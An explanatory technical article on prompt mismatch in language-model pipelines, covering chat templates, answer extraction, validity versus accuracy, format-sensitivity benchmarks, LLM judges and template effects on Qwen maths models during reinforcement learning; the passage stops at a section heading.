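# Prompt mismatch in language-model pipelines: lost validity and the limits of self-correction

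## What prompt mismatch is and what it can break

Most software built around a large language model, a program that continues text, is a pipeline in which each stage works on the output of the one before. One program builds the prompt, the model continues it, another program extracts the answer from the model's output, and a checker scores that answer or a tool acts on it. Each stage works only on text in a certain form. Prompt mismatch is a difference between the form of the prompt in use and the form that the model was trained on or that a later stage can read. The model may reason worse, or it may reason as well as before but write a correct answer that the next program cannot find. These two failures look the same in a single accuracy figure.

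### From a question to a score

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. The model receives this conversation as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words with numeric IDs. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide to training models through a web server, describes six steps in handling a request. The messages arrive as structured data, a chat template turns them into a single string, and a tokenizer splits the string into tokens. The model then generates new token IDs, the server converts these into text, and a parser turns the text into a structured reply.

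The chat template is a fixed pattern of markers and role labels. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the manual for a widely used software library, gives an example with two records. One has the role "user" and the content "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?", and the other has the role "assistant" and the content "The sun." The template for Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, turns them into one run of text: a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, an end marker, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, "The sun." and the end marker again. A line break follows every marker except the last. Mistral-7B-Instruct comes from the same base model, but its template puts a pair of instruction markers around the user's message and nothing in front of the reply.

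That exchange is complete, as a training example would be. When the model is about to answer, the string must stop where the answer should start, so many templates end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message. The template is also distinct from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of many conversations. As Sebastian Raschka explains in a guide to prompt templates, the system prompt is content, and the template marks the boundaries of that content and of every other message.

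The model's raw output must be converted into a message before it can be added to the conversation, so the parser reverses the template's work. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* describes how the parser sorts the output into fields for the reasoning, the reply and any tool call (a structured request to run a function).

A benchmark adds two more programs, an extractor that picks out the final answer and a checker that compares it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how a public ranking of open models once did this for hard maths problems. The prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to end its solution as they did, with a sentence that began "Final answer is" and closed with "I hope it is correct." The extractor looked for that sentence, an algebra library converted the answer in it into a mathematical expression,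 and the checker tested whether the expression equalled the reference. Correct answers could fail at any of these steps. When one solution gave its answer as a 5 in a typeset box, the extractor returned nothing. The checker also did not accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3.

### Input-side, output-side and history mismatch

In an input-side mismatch, the prompt's format differs from those the model was trained on. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, part of the manual for a common benchmarking tool, shows one question in two formats. By default, the tool sends "Question: What color is the sky?" and then "Answer:" as plain text. With an option switched on, it sends the same words inside the model's chat markers. A tester who forgets the option sends a chat model text without those markers. A mismatch can also be as small as one extra token. If a programmer renders the template as text and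 then runs the tokenizer with its default settings, some tokenizers add a second copy of the marker that opens the sequence.

Developers warn about such differences. OpenAI (2025) says its open gpt-oss models "will not work correctly" outside the format it trained them on, and Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, warns of significant degradation from a missing newline or a trailing space. Neither developer says how large the effect is. Raschka adds that a model can often still answer under the wrong template, especially when the request is simple. He lists symptoms that include echoing the user, writing both sides of the conversation and stopping in the wrong place.

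A language model samples its answer from a distribution, p(answer | question, template). Changing the template changes that distribution, even when the question and the model's weights stay the same. Training shaped the distribution under one template, so the answers under another depend on what carries over from that training. In this sense, an input-side mismatch is a distribution shift. The notation doesn't determine how large the shift is or whether it makes the answers worse.

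An output-side mismatch occurs when the model answers in a form that the next stage can't parse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long chains of simple steps, required an integer between two answer tags. Some models put the whole sum there, such as 39 + 51 = 90, and failed the format check even though their answers contained the right number.

Here the extractor receives a different range of texts from the one it was written for, though the model's own distribution may not have changed. P(valid), the probability of a readable output, is the part of p(answer | question, template) that falls on texts the extractor accepts. It drops if the distribution moves away from those texts or if someone swaps in a stricter extractor. XTuner, a training library, has an extractor for school maths with two settings. The strict one requires four hash signs before the number, and the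 flexible one takes the last number it finds. A reply that ends "so she pays 12 dollars" is valid only under the flexible setting. Validity therefore depends on both the output and the program that reads it, and the fault can lie in the program. Poolside traced one such fault to open-source parsers that assumed tokens would arrive one at a time. When several arrived at once, the parser silently dropped text, and the result looked exactly like a model misusing its markers.

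A history mismatch occurs in multi-turn conversations when the pipeline writes earlier turns back into the prompt differently from how the model produced them. In NVIDIA's example, the model requests the weather in San Francisco with a tool call on a single line. The server parses the call into an object, and on the next turn the template writes it back over eight lines. The content is the same, but the tokens are different. Tokens can change even when the text does not. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, describes a case where the model generates the word "HAVING" as H + AVING, but the text is later tokenized as HAV + ING. Some parsers also correct broken JSON (a standard notation for structured data) without reporting it, so the model next reads the corrected version instead of what it wrote.

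For a later turn, the distribution is p(answer | question, template, history), and the shift is in the history. This shift can grow because every turn adds text that the pipeline can rewrite. It matters most directly in reinforcement learning, where a trainer adjusts the model using the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled. NVIDIA warns that if the trainer computes those probabilities over different tokens, a large enough discrepancy typically crashes the run.

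Some rewriting of the model's output is correct, however. OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning from earlier finished replies but keep it during a chain of tool calls. It also tells them to replace the marker that stopped generation with an ordinary end marker. A developer who pasted the output back unchanged would avoid a history mismatch but create an input-side one.

### Unreadable answers and wrong answers

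Validity means that the next stage can read and use an output, whether or not it is right. Accuracy is the share of all items whose answer is both valid and right, so an unreadable answer counts as wrong. It follows that

accuracy = P(valid) × P(right | valid)

where P(right | valid) is the share of right answers among the readable ones. This is just the definition of conditional probability, and it holds exactly for any test that counts in this way.

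In a made-up test of 1,000 questions, 98% of the outputs under the usual template are valid and 81.6% of those are right, which gives an accuracy of 80%. Under a new template, 60% are valid and 83.3% of those are right, which gives 50%. The whole 30-point fall in this example comes from lost validity, since the valid outputs are right slightly more often than before.

But the 600 items that remain readable may be the easier ones. Suppose the model got 540 of them right under the usual template. It now gets 500, so 40 of the 300 lost points come from answers that became wrong but stayed readable, even though P(right | valid) went up. The other 260 come from items that became unreadable, and the score doesn't show whether the model still answered them correctly.

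Extraction failure rates in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) give some reason to worry about this in practice. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, a pattern-matching extractor failed on 0.1% of ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 21.2% of GPQA, which has graduate-level ones. It also failed more often on GPQA for most of the other models listed. But for the smallest EuroLLM model, it failed more often on ARC Easy (98.7%) than on GPQA (83.0%), so the direction needs checking each time. A sound comparison uses the same items on both sides.

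An extractor can also return something but misread the answer. When a response ended with the required closing sentence containing the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, the old leaderboard described by Hugging Face extracted "0". In the identity above, that answer counts as valid but wrong, even though the error was entirely in the extraction.

Papers also differ in what they count. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of models as reviewers of formalised mathematics, includes unreadable outputs in the denominator of accuracy but excludes them from precision and recall. The error breakdown in *TempoBench* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, covers only parsed steps, so its "correct" column is a version of P(right | valid). *The Format Tax* (2026) reports validity alongside a lenient accuracy that accepts a correct answer in any format. These choices are all acceptable, but a score of 60% under one is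 not comparable to 60% under another.

### What self-correction could repair

An obvious and easy remedy is to have the model review its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction when the model revises with no outside information about whether it was wrong. The paper's usual procedure has three prompts: answer the question, review the answer, answer again. In correction with feedback, the model revises in response to an outside signal, such as a parser error, a test result or a message from a proof checker. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) stresses that gains from outside signals do not necessarily show that a model can find its own mistakes.

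A model can also correct itself within a single answer, without a second prompt. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wage problem with overtime at 1.2 times a $10 hourly rate. The solution mistakenly uses 1.5 and gets $15. In the next sentence, the model writes that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2, and it continues with $12.

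Intrinsic self-correction could in principle repair an output-side mismatch, because the review prompt can restate the required form and the model can check its answer against a format rule. Stav and colleagues think a second look is most promising for explicit constraints, which format rules resemble. Any improvement may then come more from the restated instruction than from the review. Huang and colleagues trace some published gains to follow-up prompts that described the task more fully than the first prompt had. A repaired format also counts towards the format margin of an accuracy change, which is separate from its content margin. Self-correction is unlikely to repair an input-side mismatch, because the review prompt normally passes through the same faulty template. Each extra turn also gives the pipeline another reply to rewrite, which can introduce a history mismatch.

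Feedback works best for output-side mismatch. If the model wrote a sum where an integer was required, an error message stating that requirement gives it nearly everything it needs to fix the output. With an input-side or history mismatch, a failed test may lead to a better answer, but the template stays the same until a person or another program changes it. The usefulness of feedback also depends on what it contains. If the pipeline reports only "wrong" when a right answer is in a form it can't read, the model may abandon the right answer. A parser that silently repairs broken JSON gives the model no feedback.

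Within a single answer, a model could correct some effects of an input-side mismatch, such as a slip that an unfamiliar template made more likely. It could also correct some effects of an output-side mismatch, for example by restating its result in the required form before it stops. Correcting itself this way adds no new turn for the pipeline to rewrite, but it cannot restore earlier turns that the pipeline has already altered.

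### When the questions change instead

Prompt mismatch is easy to confuse with a change in what people ask. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied that change, which they call natural prompt distribution shift, in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took the English requests from WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, and grouped them by date, type of user and place. They then made 192 pairings of training data with test prompts from a later period or a different group, and fine-tuned 81 models from three small open base models. GPT-4o judged whether each model's responses were better than those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on requests from the same group as the test prompts.

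The models trained on other data lost 73% of these contests on average. This figure measures how often they lost to a better-matched rival, not how far their accuracy fell. The results varied widely by type of mismatch. Across time, the models lost 44% and won 37%, while across user groups and across places they lost about 88% and won almost none.

The size of the shift does not explain that spread very well. On MAUVE, a measure of similarity between collections of text, random samples of the data scored 0.96, different user groups 0.61 and different periods 0.54. User groups were more alike than periods, yet they produced twice the losses. Various OpenAI models wrote the training answers, which changed along with the prompts, and this may explain part of the gap.

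In the notation above, Seegmiller and Preum vary the question, whereas prompt mismatch varies the template, the reader or the rewritten history while the question stays fixed. Restoring the old template immediately fixes an input-side mismatch, but it doesn't help a model whose users have begun to ask about other things. That model needs new training data. An operator can tell the two problems apart by running the old questions through the current pipeline and checking whether the scores have dropped. The distinction is a little less clear when users change how they write their prompts. In the pairs of prompts that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later requests tended to be longer and to contain explicit formatting rules, and heavy users often reused a template they had written themselves.

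## Benchmarks where only the layout of the prompt changes

A simple test of input-side mismatch keeps the question, worked examples and model fixed and changes only the prompt's layout, for example by replacing a colon with a dash, "Answer" with "ANSWER", or a line break with a space. These changes don't alter the meaning, so a stable pipeline should score the same. Since 2023, researchers have reported effects ranging from almost nothing to more than 80 points. Much of the disagreement is about scoring, because a new layout can change the model's answer or only whether the scorer recognises it.

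### The search for the best and worst format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grammar to generate prompt layouts. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A spacer, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style (A, 1 or I) and a wrapper such as brackets. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so they can differ only in separators, spacing, capitals and numbering. Further rules exclude unnatural layouts, and if the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

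The test set was 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. For a set of formats p₁ … pₙ, the measure of sensitivity is

spread = max accuracy(pᵢ) − min accuracy(pᵢ)

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 examples would take 320,000 model calls per task. FormatSpread, the search program, needs fewer because it treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a limited number of trials must be used to find the best of many options. The program keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples, and updates that format's distribution with the result. It uses half of its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 evaluations, its estimate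 came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats gave an error of up to four points.

With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The paper's best-known figure is a spread of 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. In the wider search over 320 formats, the spread reached almost 88 points with LLaMA-2-70B and 56 points with GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's median spread was only 6.4 points. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

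When one prompt format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing models on a single format is therefore risky. Sclar and colleagues found a 14% probability that switching formats would reverse the ranking of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B by at least two points.

Most of these results came from ranking the valid options by the probability the model gave them. This method always produces a readable answer, so P(valid) is 1 and the whole spread comes from which option ranks first. One task asks which of four types of stereotype a passage contains. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would get 25%, so the low score looks more like a strong bias towards certain wrong labels than missing knowledge.

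The paper also scored generated text by checking whether it began with the right answer. This reversed the result on the stereotype task, where the layout with colons got 61.2% and the one without got 33.2%. Median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy correlated with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, at 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. So lost validity was already part of format sensitivity in 2023, but the ranking results show it was not the only part.

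### Attempts to reduce the spread

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five remedies on 52 tasks from the same collection, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

Batch Calibration corrects for label bias after the model has run. For each label y, it subtracts the average log-probability of that label over a batch of B questions:

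answer = argmax over y of [ log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σ log p(y | xᵢ) ]

If a layout makes "A" more likely by the same factor on every question, the average for "A" rises equally and the subtraction cancels the bias. Template Ensembles average the label probabilities over several formats. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding replaces random tokens in the input and penalises answers whose probabilities vary as a result. The other two remedies use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. One trains on the same examples in many formats, and the other also penalises the model for answering differently when the layout changes.

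Batch Calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. This suggests that much of the spread under probability ranking is label bias like that in the stereotype example. Template Ensembles reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can pull down the average. LoRA with varied formats gave the highest accuracy but reduced the spread on only one model. Adding the penalty to LoRA worsened both accuracy and spread.

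Some of these gains disappeared when the data changed. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label the right answer to 90% of the questions, Batch Calibration fell from second place to third among the five methods they ranked, behind the plain prompt. The common label now had a high average because it was usually correct, but the method still subtracted that average. LoRA stayed first, although its score fell too. New combinations of familiar separators and capitals hardly affected it, but when its training examples came from a different dataset, its accuracy dropped below that of the plain prompt.

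Two frontier models of the time were much less sensitive to format. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The frontier models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. A majority vote over several formats, which needs only the final answers, reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

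GPT-4o looked far less stable in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study changed only the character between the worked examples, trying 30 characters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its mean was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case. The open models had spreads of 16 to 29 points, and Llama 3.1 70B was barely more stable than the 8B version.

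These accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. But Su and colleagues also found signs of a change inside the model. In a task where Llama 3.1 8B looked up a key in a list, its attention to the right key was 25% higher when the examples were separated by a line break instead of a space. Telling the model which character separated the examples also raised average accuracy on the benchmarks. Part of the problem may be that the model can't easily tell where one example ends and the next begins.

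### A judge in place of the rigid scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested four small open models and three models from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark. GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts, so the templates differ in wording and requested reply as well as layout. For example, one asks for the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", while another just ends with "Response:".

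The researchers compared each benchmark's usual rigid scoring with a language-model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which must be a slip, because twelve values with that standard deviation can span only about 2.5 points; a range of 1.7 would fit.

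Model rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from a check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
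|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH was an exception, since its rigid scorer was already as steady as the judge. This supports the paper's argument because that scorer simplifies expressions and tests whether they are equivalent. Qwen-2 on ARC-Challenge was another exception, since its accuracy varied little under either method. On GPQA the judge raised the correlation only to 0.50, so the ranking of the four open models still changed a good deal from template to template.

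On the three multiple-choice benchmarks (the first three rows), the rigid method ranked the probabilities of the options, while the judge read replies that the model had written. This weakens the comparison, because the two methods differ in the task they gave the model as well as in how strictly they scored it. A template that asks for a whole sentence also fits badly with a scorer that looks up the probability of a bare option. This may be why Gemma-2 was so erratic under probability ranking here, yet had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points under the same method in the tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, whose prompts gave two worked examples in the same format as the question. A cleaner comparison would keep the generated text fixed and change only how the answer is extracted from it.

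The human check also supports a more limited conclusion than the paper's. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA that share was 48%. The models decoded greedily, always taking the most likely token, so deliberate random sampling did not cause these changes. The judge removed most of the variation in scores across templates, but accuracy can stay level while many answers change, as long as the gains and losses cancel.

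### What a judge can hide

A judge tests whether a reply contains the right answer in any form, but most pipelines are stricter. A program that expects a bare JSON object will reject a correct answer inside a code block, and its user gets nothing. A lenient judge pushes P(valid) close to 1, which is useful for finding out what the model can do but overstates the accuracy of a pipeline with a strict parser, since that pipeline loses the correct answers it can't parse.

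In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured the readability and accuracy of answers from four open models on seven question-answering tasks. The prompts used five "wrappers", including a plain request, strict JSON and an answer between delimiters. Across the wrappers, Phi-4's accuracy varied by an average of 76 points and its share of readable answers by 97. Gemma-2-9B's figures were 55 and 74. Qwen-2.5-72B's were only 2.4 and 0.3, so its accuracy changed slightly even though its answers stayed readable.

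Phi-4's JSON results show how such a collapse happens. The prompt prohibited markdown, but 85.3% of the replies began with a markdown code fence. The extractor could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. A judge, or an extractor that strips code fences, would probably have recovered many of the answers. The effect sizes call for some caution because the wrappers specify different outputs as well as different layouts. Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, even when the wrapper called for reasoning before the answer, which must have cut some replies short.

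Requiring a certain output format can also damage the reasoning, which no judge can repair. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), asking for JSON on hard maths problems reduced accuracy by 36 points for Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by 28 for GPT-4o-mini and by 12 for GPT-4o. Delaying the formatting recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. XML caused similar losses, so a quirk of JSON parsing is unlikely to be the cause.

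The judge also has its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges chose between responses under two equivalent judging prompts, and the preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases. Matching a reply to a reference answer is an easier task, and Hua and colleagues found close agreement between their judge and the human markers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.92 overall but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the answers are free-form phrases about a story.

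### Layout compared with wording

Answers also change when a question is reworded, even when a lenient judge scores them. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchDrift, a tool for measuring this. One language model rewrites a benchmark problem by rephrasing it, changing names, adding a persona such as a chef or a farmer, or altering the structure or layout. A second model discards any version whose correct answer has changed. The tested model then answers the original and every remaining version, and a judge scores the replies, accepting "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer.

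The study tested eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewrites per problem. On average, the answer changed from right to wrong under at least one rewrite for 45.9% of the problems, and from wrong to right for 28.8%. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in all of them.

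Those worst and best cases are less dramatic than they sound, because they depend on the number of attempts. If each of 20 rewrites independently broke 4% of the right answers, only 44% of those answers would survive all 20. The paper also stresses that strong models lose more than they gain from rewriting, but this is partly because a model that scores 93% can gain at most 7 points.

Of all the types of rewrite, changing whitespace broke the fewest right answers (11.7%), and rewriting the problem as a series of smaller questions broke the most (48.9%). Wording can therefore do about four times as much damage as spacing, but spacing still matters even when the judge accepts any form of the right answer. The models largely agreed on which rewrites did the most damage, with a mean rank correlation of 0.77. Sclar and colleagues found only weak agreement between models on formats, but the two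 studies compared different kinds of change.

Thakur and colleagues did not check their validator or judge against human readers, but they reran the study with other models in those roles. This lowered the average share of broken problems by up to 12 points but hardly changed which models were most fragile. One of the paper's examples shows why a human check matters. The original problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. The rewrite, as abridged in the paper, contains only questions and no measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. If the full rewrite also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the validator had passed an unsolvable problem.

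### How large the effect of layout is now

For capable models answering short questions, changing only the prompt's layout now usually shifts accuracy by a few points. The clearest figures are still from 2025, when the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, with 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Those tests covered ten tasks and a limited set of formats, and a wider search would find larger gaps. They also did not change the chat template, unlike tests of the Qwen maths models.

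For reasoning models, the effect of layout can be too small to separate from noise. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by about as much. At that accuracy, the standard error from 198 questions is about three points, so the test could not have detected a small effect. Epoch AI found larger differences in agentic coding, where changing the software around the model moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. That software also supplies the tools, so an unknown part of the difference is due to layout.

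Layout can affect a model even when its answer stays the same. In a case study in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the model still chose the correct answer, D, after "Answer" was changed to "ANSWER" in the prompt. But the estimated contributions of different parts of the input to that choice changed, and some changed sign. This is only one example, and the change would not affect a pipeline that uses only the final letter.

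Layout effects are generally small, and long prompts are the main exception. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models in July 2026, with the same content presented as markdown, plain text, prose and a table. The plain-text version is the markdown version with the markup removed, so comparing those two isolates the effect of layout, but the prose version also changes the wording.

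In one experiment, the prompt contained between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. No model followed rules written in markdown reliably better than rules in plain text, and one Qwen model did better with plain text. Once there were 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any layout. In the other experiment, the models answered questions about a fictional world described in 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall was nearly perfect in every layout up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. At 128,000 tokens, one model was 48 points more accurate with its best layout than with its worst.

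The gaps grew as a model approached the limit of the context it could use. Length may explain some of this, since the more heavily formatted versions needed 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text for the same facts. Near the limit, models typically failed by refusing to answer. Refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%, and the models never invented missing facts. Eliav found that no layout was best throughout, and that the best one for one model and length was the worst for another. Developers working with long prompts therefore need to test the layout on their own model, at the length they will use.

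## Maths models given templates they were not trained on

Replacing the whole template can lower a model's score far more than changing a separator. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that one open maths model scored 38% on average when given only the question, and 0% under a template that suits some other models. Many papers have used models like this one to study how much reinforcement learning improves reasoning, and a badly matched template lowers the baseline for measuring that improvement.

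### Four ways to ask the same question

The study's main subjects were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not further trained to act as chat assistants. Interest in base models grew after DeepSeek produced R1-Zero, a strong reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to one.

Liu and colleagues compared three templates. The R1 template, which DeepSeek wrote for R1-Zero, describes in plain English a conversation between a user and an assistant. It asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags and ends with the tag that opens the reasoning. The Qwen-Math template uses the Qwen family's chat markers, with a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a typeset box. The "no template" condition is the question alone. For comparison, they also used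 the traditional prompt for a base model, which puts four worked examples before the question.

The five benchmarks were AIME 2024 and AMC (American school competitions, with AIME the harder), MATH500 (500 competition problems of mixed difficulty), Minerva Math (university-level science and maths) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). The models decoded greedily, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The averages below give each benchmark equal weight.

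| Prompt | 1.5B, average | 1.5B, MATH500 | 7B, average | 7B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 61.8 | 38.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 50.4 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

One published number behind these averages is a misprint. The paper gives the 7B model 0.2 on AIME 2024 without a template. AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points and a score of 0.2% is impossible. An average of 38.2 requires a score of about 20%, or 6 correct answers out of 30, so the score seems to have been left as a fraction. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-evaluated many models under standard conditions, gives the same model 20.7% on AIME 2024.

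### Why the bare question worked best

Qwen's developers included question-and-answer pairs in these models' pretraining data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the developers joined each question directly to its answer and trained the models to predict the combined text. If so, the models saw bare questions in training, and every template is an input-side mismatch, including the one with Qwen's own chat markers.

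A second experiment fits this account. The researchers gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH training set, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply attempted to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models attempted every question without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models attempted more questions with the R1 template than without one, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate without a template. The R1 template therefore helped some models behave like assistants, but it greatly reduced the larger Qwen maths model's score.

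Liu and colleagues also tried to recreate the effect in Llama-3.2-3B. A version with extra training on mathematical web text averaged 6.0% on the five benchmarks. After two further passes over joined questions and answers, the average fell to 0.14%. Reinforcement learning under the R1 template then raised the first version to 14.8% and the second to 20.7%. Training on joined text seems to have given the model useful knowledge that it couldn't show at first, much as with the 7B Qwen model. But the paper doesn't report how the second version did on bare questions, which would have tested this directly.

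Another possible explanation is that the model memorised the test questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40% of a MATH500 problem without a template, reproduced the rest word for word and gave an answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different problem. If the pretraining data contained benchmark problems followed by their solutions, a bare question would be the best cue for recalling them. Memorisation is compatible with the joined-text hypothesis, but it would make the 69% score on MATH500 a poor measure of reasoning.

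### What a score of zero contains

The paper reports accuracy but not P(valid), so we can't tell exactly how much of the 7B model's zero accuracy comes from unreadable answers and how much from wrong ones. Worse reasoning alone probably isn't the cause, because a model that solves 69% of MATH500 should get at least a few of the easiest problems right even when it reasons badly. More likely, something stopped nearly every reply from counting. The model may have drifted away from the question, run out of tokens or put its answer where the checker didn't find it.

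Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) show in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* how lost validity can produce almost the same score. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 10,000 maths questions and asked for only a boxed answer, within 50 tokens. Accuracy was 0.1%, and 99.5% of the replies contained no box. Adding one trivial example, "What is 1+1?" with a boxed 2 as its answer, raised accuracy to 22.6% and cut the share of replies without a box to 1.0%.

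Dividing accuracy by the share of boxed replies gives P(right | valid), the accuracy among valid replies. This was about 20% before the change (0.1%/0.5%) and 23% after it (22.6%/99%). The first figure is very rough because its inputs are rounded and few replies were readable, but nearly all of the increase in overall accuracy came from higher validity.

However, a box doesn't guarantee a usable answer. Under the same prompt, 43.8% of Qwen3-8B's replies copied the placeholder word "ANSWER" into the box. A test that only checks for a box would count those replies as valid.

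The 1.5B Qwen maths model's results are harder to interpret than the 7B model's. It scored 21.2% on MATH500 under the R1 template, compared with 61.8% on bare questions, so the checker could parse at least a fifth of its replies. Some of the 40-point drop may come from worse reasoning, and the training runs provide some evidence for this.

### Training from a mismatched start

Liu and colleagues next trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning under each of the three templates. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They did this with each of four sets of questions: 57,000 varied problems, 12,000 competition problems from MATH, 8,000 school problems from GSM8K and 2,000 basic arithmetic problems from ASDiv.

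Given a suitable question set, the model reached an average of about 40% under every template. The gains therefore depended mostly on the starting points. They were about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with none. A paper that reported only the first run would credit training with 32 points, although the untrained model could already get 25 of them from a bare question. For any template T,

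gain(T) = [after(T) − before(best)] + [before(best) − before(T)]

where "best" is the best prompt found for the untrained model. The second bracket is the cost of the mismatch at the start. Training can remove that cost without teaching any new mathematics. The first bracket can still include better formatting or steadier answers, so it isn't a pure measure of new reasoning either.

The paper's own best 7B model improves substantially even under this stricter comparison. Training under the Qwen-Math template raised its average from 26.5% to 51.4%, a gain of 24.9 points. Measured from the bare-question score, the gain is 13.2 points, about half as large.

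The best training questions also depended on the template. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on the simple GSM8K problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder benchmarks. Under the R1 template, accuracy plateaued at a lower level when the question set was narrow. This suggests that the model had to relearn some of its reasoning under that template, as well as the form of its answers. Simple problems should have been enough to restore the form alone, because easy and hard problems need the same form.

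### Starting scores that were too low

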